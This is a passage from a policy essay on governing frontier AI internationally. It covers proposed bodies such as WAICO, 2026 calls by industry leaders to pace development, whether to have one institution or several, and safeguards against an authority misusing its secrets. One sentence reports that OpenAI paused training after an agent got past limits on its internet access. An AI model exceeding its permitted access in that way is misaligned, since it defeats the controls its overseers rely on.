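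| WAICO | Members, by choice | Not publicly known | Not publicly known | A Council of members | Any state may join; no known limit on China's influence |

The proposed institutions that could prove the most would also hold the most secrets. Certification and WAICO would concentrate little knowledge in an international office, but a government with no developers in its country would therefore learn little from them about a particular frontier model.

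### Calls to pace the frontier

In the summer of 2026, people inside the companies asked for something quicker than a new institution. Employees signed an open letter calling for companies to pace frontier development. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which followed on 12 September, proposes independent evaluators inside each company, coordination among developers on the speed of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic could commit to only the first of these on its own.

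Sam Altman agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). President Trump said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Axios.

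Evaluators have since begun work at Anthropic and OpenAI, but the antitrust lawsuit has hindered coordination among developers. The clearest slowdown was a decision by OpenAI alone, which paused training of its most capable models in September after an agent got past limits on its internet access (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models*, 2026). The US and Chinese governments have announced a channel for incidents but no limit on development.

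A pact among developers to slow down would also leave the information about compliance with them. Each firm would know whether it had slowed down but would have to trust the others, and most governments would learn of a pause from a company's website. An international body could record what each developer had promised and whether outside evaluators had confirmed that it kept the promise, without setting the pace of development itself.

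### One body or several

A single body could act quickly in an emergency, since a developer would have one office to notify. But creating it could take many years. The IAEA opened in 1957, 12 years after Hiroshima. Smaller groups can start sooner. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) warn in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* that locking in a badly designed central body could be worse than leaving governance fragmented.

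A firm trying to capture a single central body has fewer people to persuade than if there were several bodies. But with several, it can take its case to the one most likely to agree with it. The AI for Good Global Commission, which first met in July 2026 according to Tanner and colleagues, has about 44 members, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. A developer that dislikes a finding by the UN Panel could seek a milder one from the commission.

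Overlapping international meetings are hardest on small states. The G7 summit, the Global Dialogue, a UN technology summit, a UN forum on the information society and China's AI conference all took place within about five weeks in 2026, and a ministry with three AI specialists could hardly prepare for them all. In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) favour a UN-centred system partly because of such fragmentation. Contributors to their report included staff of Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and other companies the system would govern.

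Overlap between institutions helps when one of them fails, as it did when China grounded the 737 MAX. It can also help states avoid choosing sides. The United States leads its own group, Pax Silica, which aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals and had 24 signatories after its June 2026 summit. Some participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise feared that Pax Silica and WAICO would deepen a division into two camps, but Kazakhstan joined both within a month.

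Chesterman accepts that overlapping institutions can experiment and learn from each other, but doubts that there is time for this. The best arrangement probably differs by task. A register of chips or a system for urgent warnings works badly when split between institutions, because chips can be hidden in the gaps between registers. Testing benefits from several independent bodies, which are less likely to all make the same mistake. One participant in the discussion saw the UN's most plausible role as the conductor of an orchestra, which would suit this mix of unified and separate institutions.

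### When the authority holds the secrets

A strong international authority could know where every large computing cluster is, how each developer's safeguards fail and which training methods work best. If it could also stop training runs, whoever controlled the authority could hold back every rival. Voters could not remove its leaders, and a country that left might lose its supply of chips. A laboratory with the only frontier model would be even more dangerous, because a few people could use the model without anyone else's cooperation.

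Powerful members have misused an inspection body before. The UN commission that searched Iraq for forbidden weapons in the 1990s relied on governments to lend it experts and equipment. In January 1999, American officials acknowledged to newspapers that the United States had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraq's military. That December, the Security Council replaced the commission with one whose inspectors were UN employees.

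The authority could make it harder for one member to take the data by splitting the key to its records among five custodians, so that any three could open the records together but two would learn nothing. If each custodian independently has a 10% chance of falling under a hostile state's control, the chance that at least three do is about 0.9%. If each independently has a 10% chance of refusing to help in an emergency, the chance that the records cannot be opened is also about 0.9%. Requiring all five custodians would make theft almost impossible, but it would raise the chance of an urgent search being blocked to 41%. The risks would be higher than these estimates if three of the custodians belonged to one alliance, and splitting the key would not prevent inspectors from disclosing what they remember.

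Rotating staff keeps a small group from making itself indispensable. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons generally limits its employees to seven years, and it loses experienced inspectors as a result. At a similar organisation for AI, many departing staff would probably join developers and take what they had learned with them.

Public minutes would let outsiders see who pressed for a decision, but they can inhibit discussion. In 1993 the US Federal Reserve agreed to publish full transcripts of its meetings on interest rates after a five-year delay. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008) that officials then became less willing to voice disagreement. An AI authority could publish its decisions and reasons at once and the arguments later, without names.

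Courts can protect those the authority accuses. In 2001 the Security Council froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman suspected of supporting al-Qaeda, without showing him the evidence. The EU's highest court struck down the European measures against him in 2008 because he had been given no chance to respond, and the Security Council created an ombudsperson the next year to review such cases. A developer ordered to stop training on the basis of secret evidence would have a similar complaint, but could not wait seven years for a ruling. A court for AI would need the power to suspend an order within days and judges cleared to see the evidence.

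An expiry date forces members to renegotiate before a temporary advantage becomes permanent. When the United States and its partners founded the satellite network Intelsat in 1964, an American company held 61% of the votes. The terms were interim, and the permanent ones that took effect in 1973 capped any member's vote at 40%. Unlike Intelsat, an AI authority could hold model weights. If its mandate ran out, its members would have to decide who received the weights and records, or how to prove that nobody had kept a copy.
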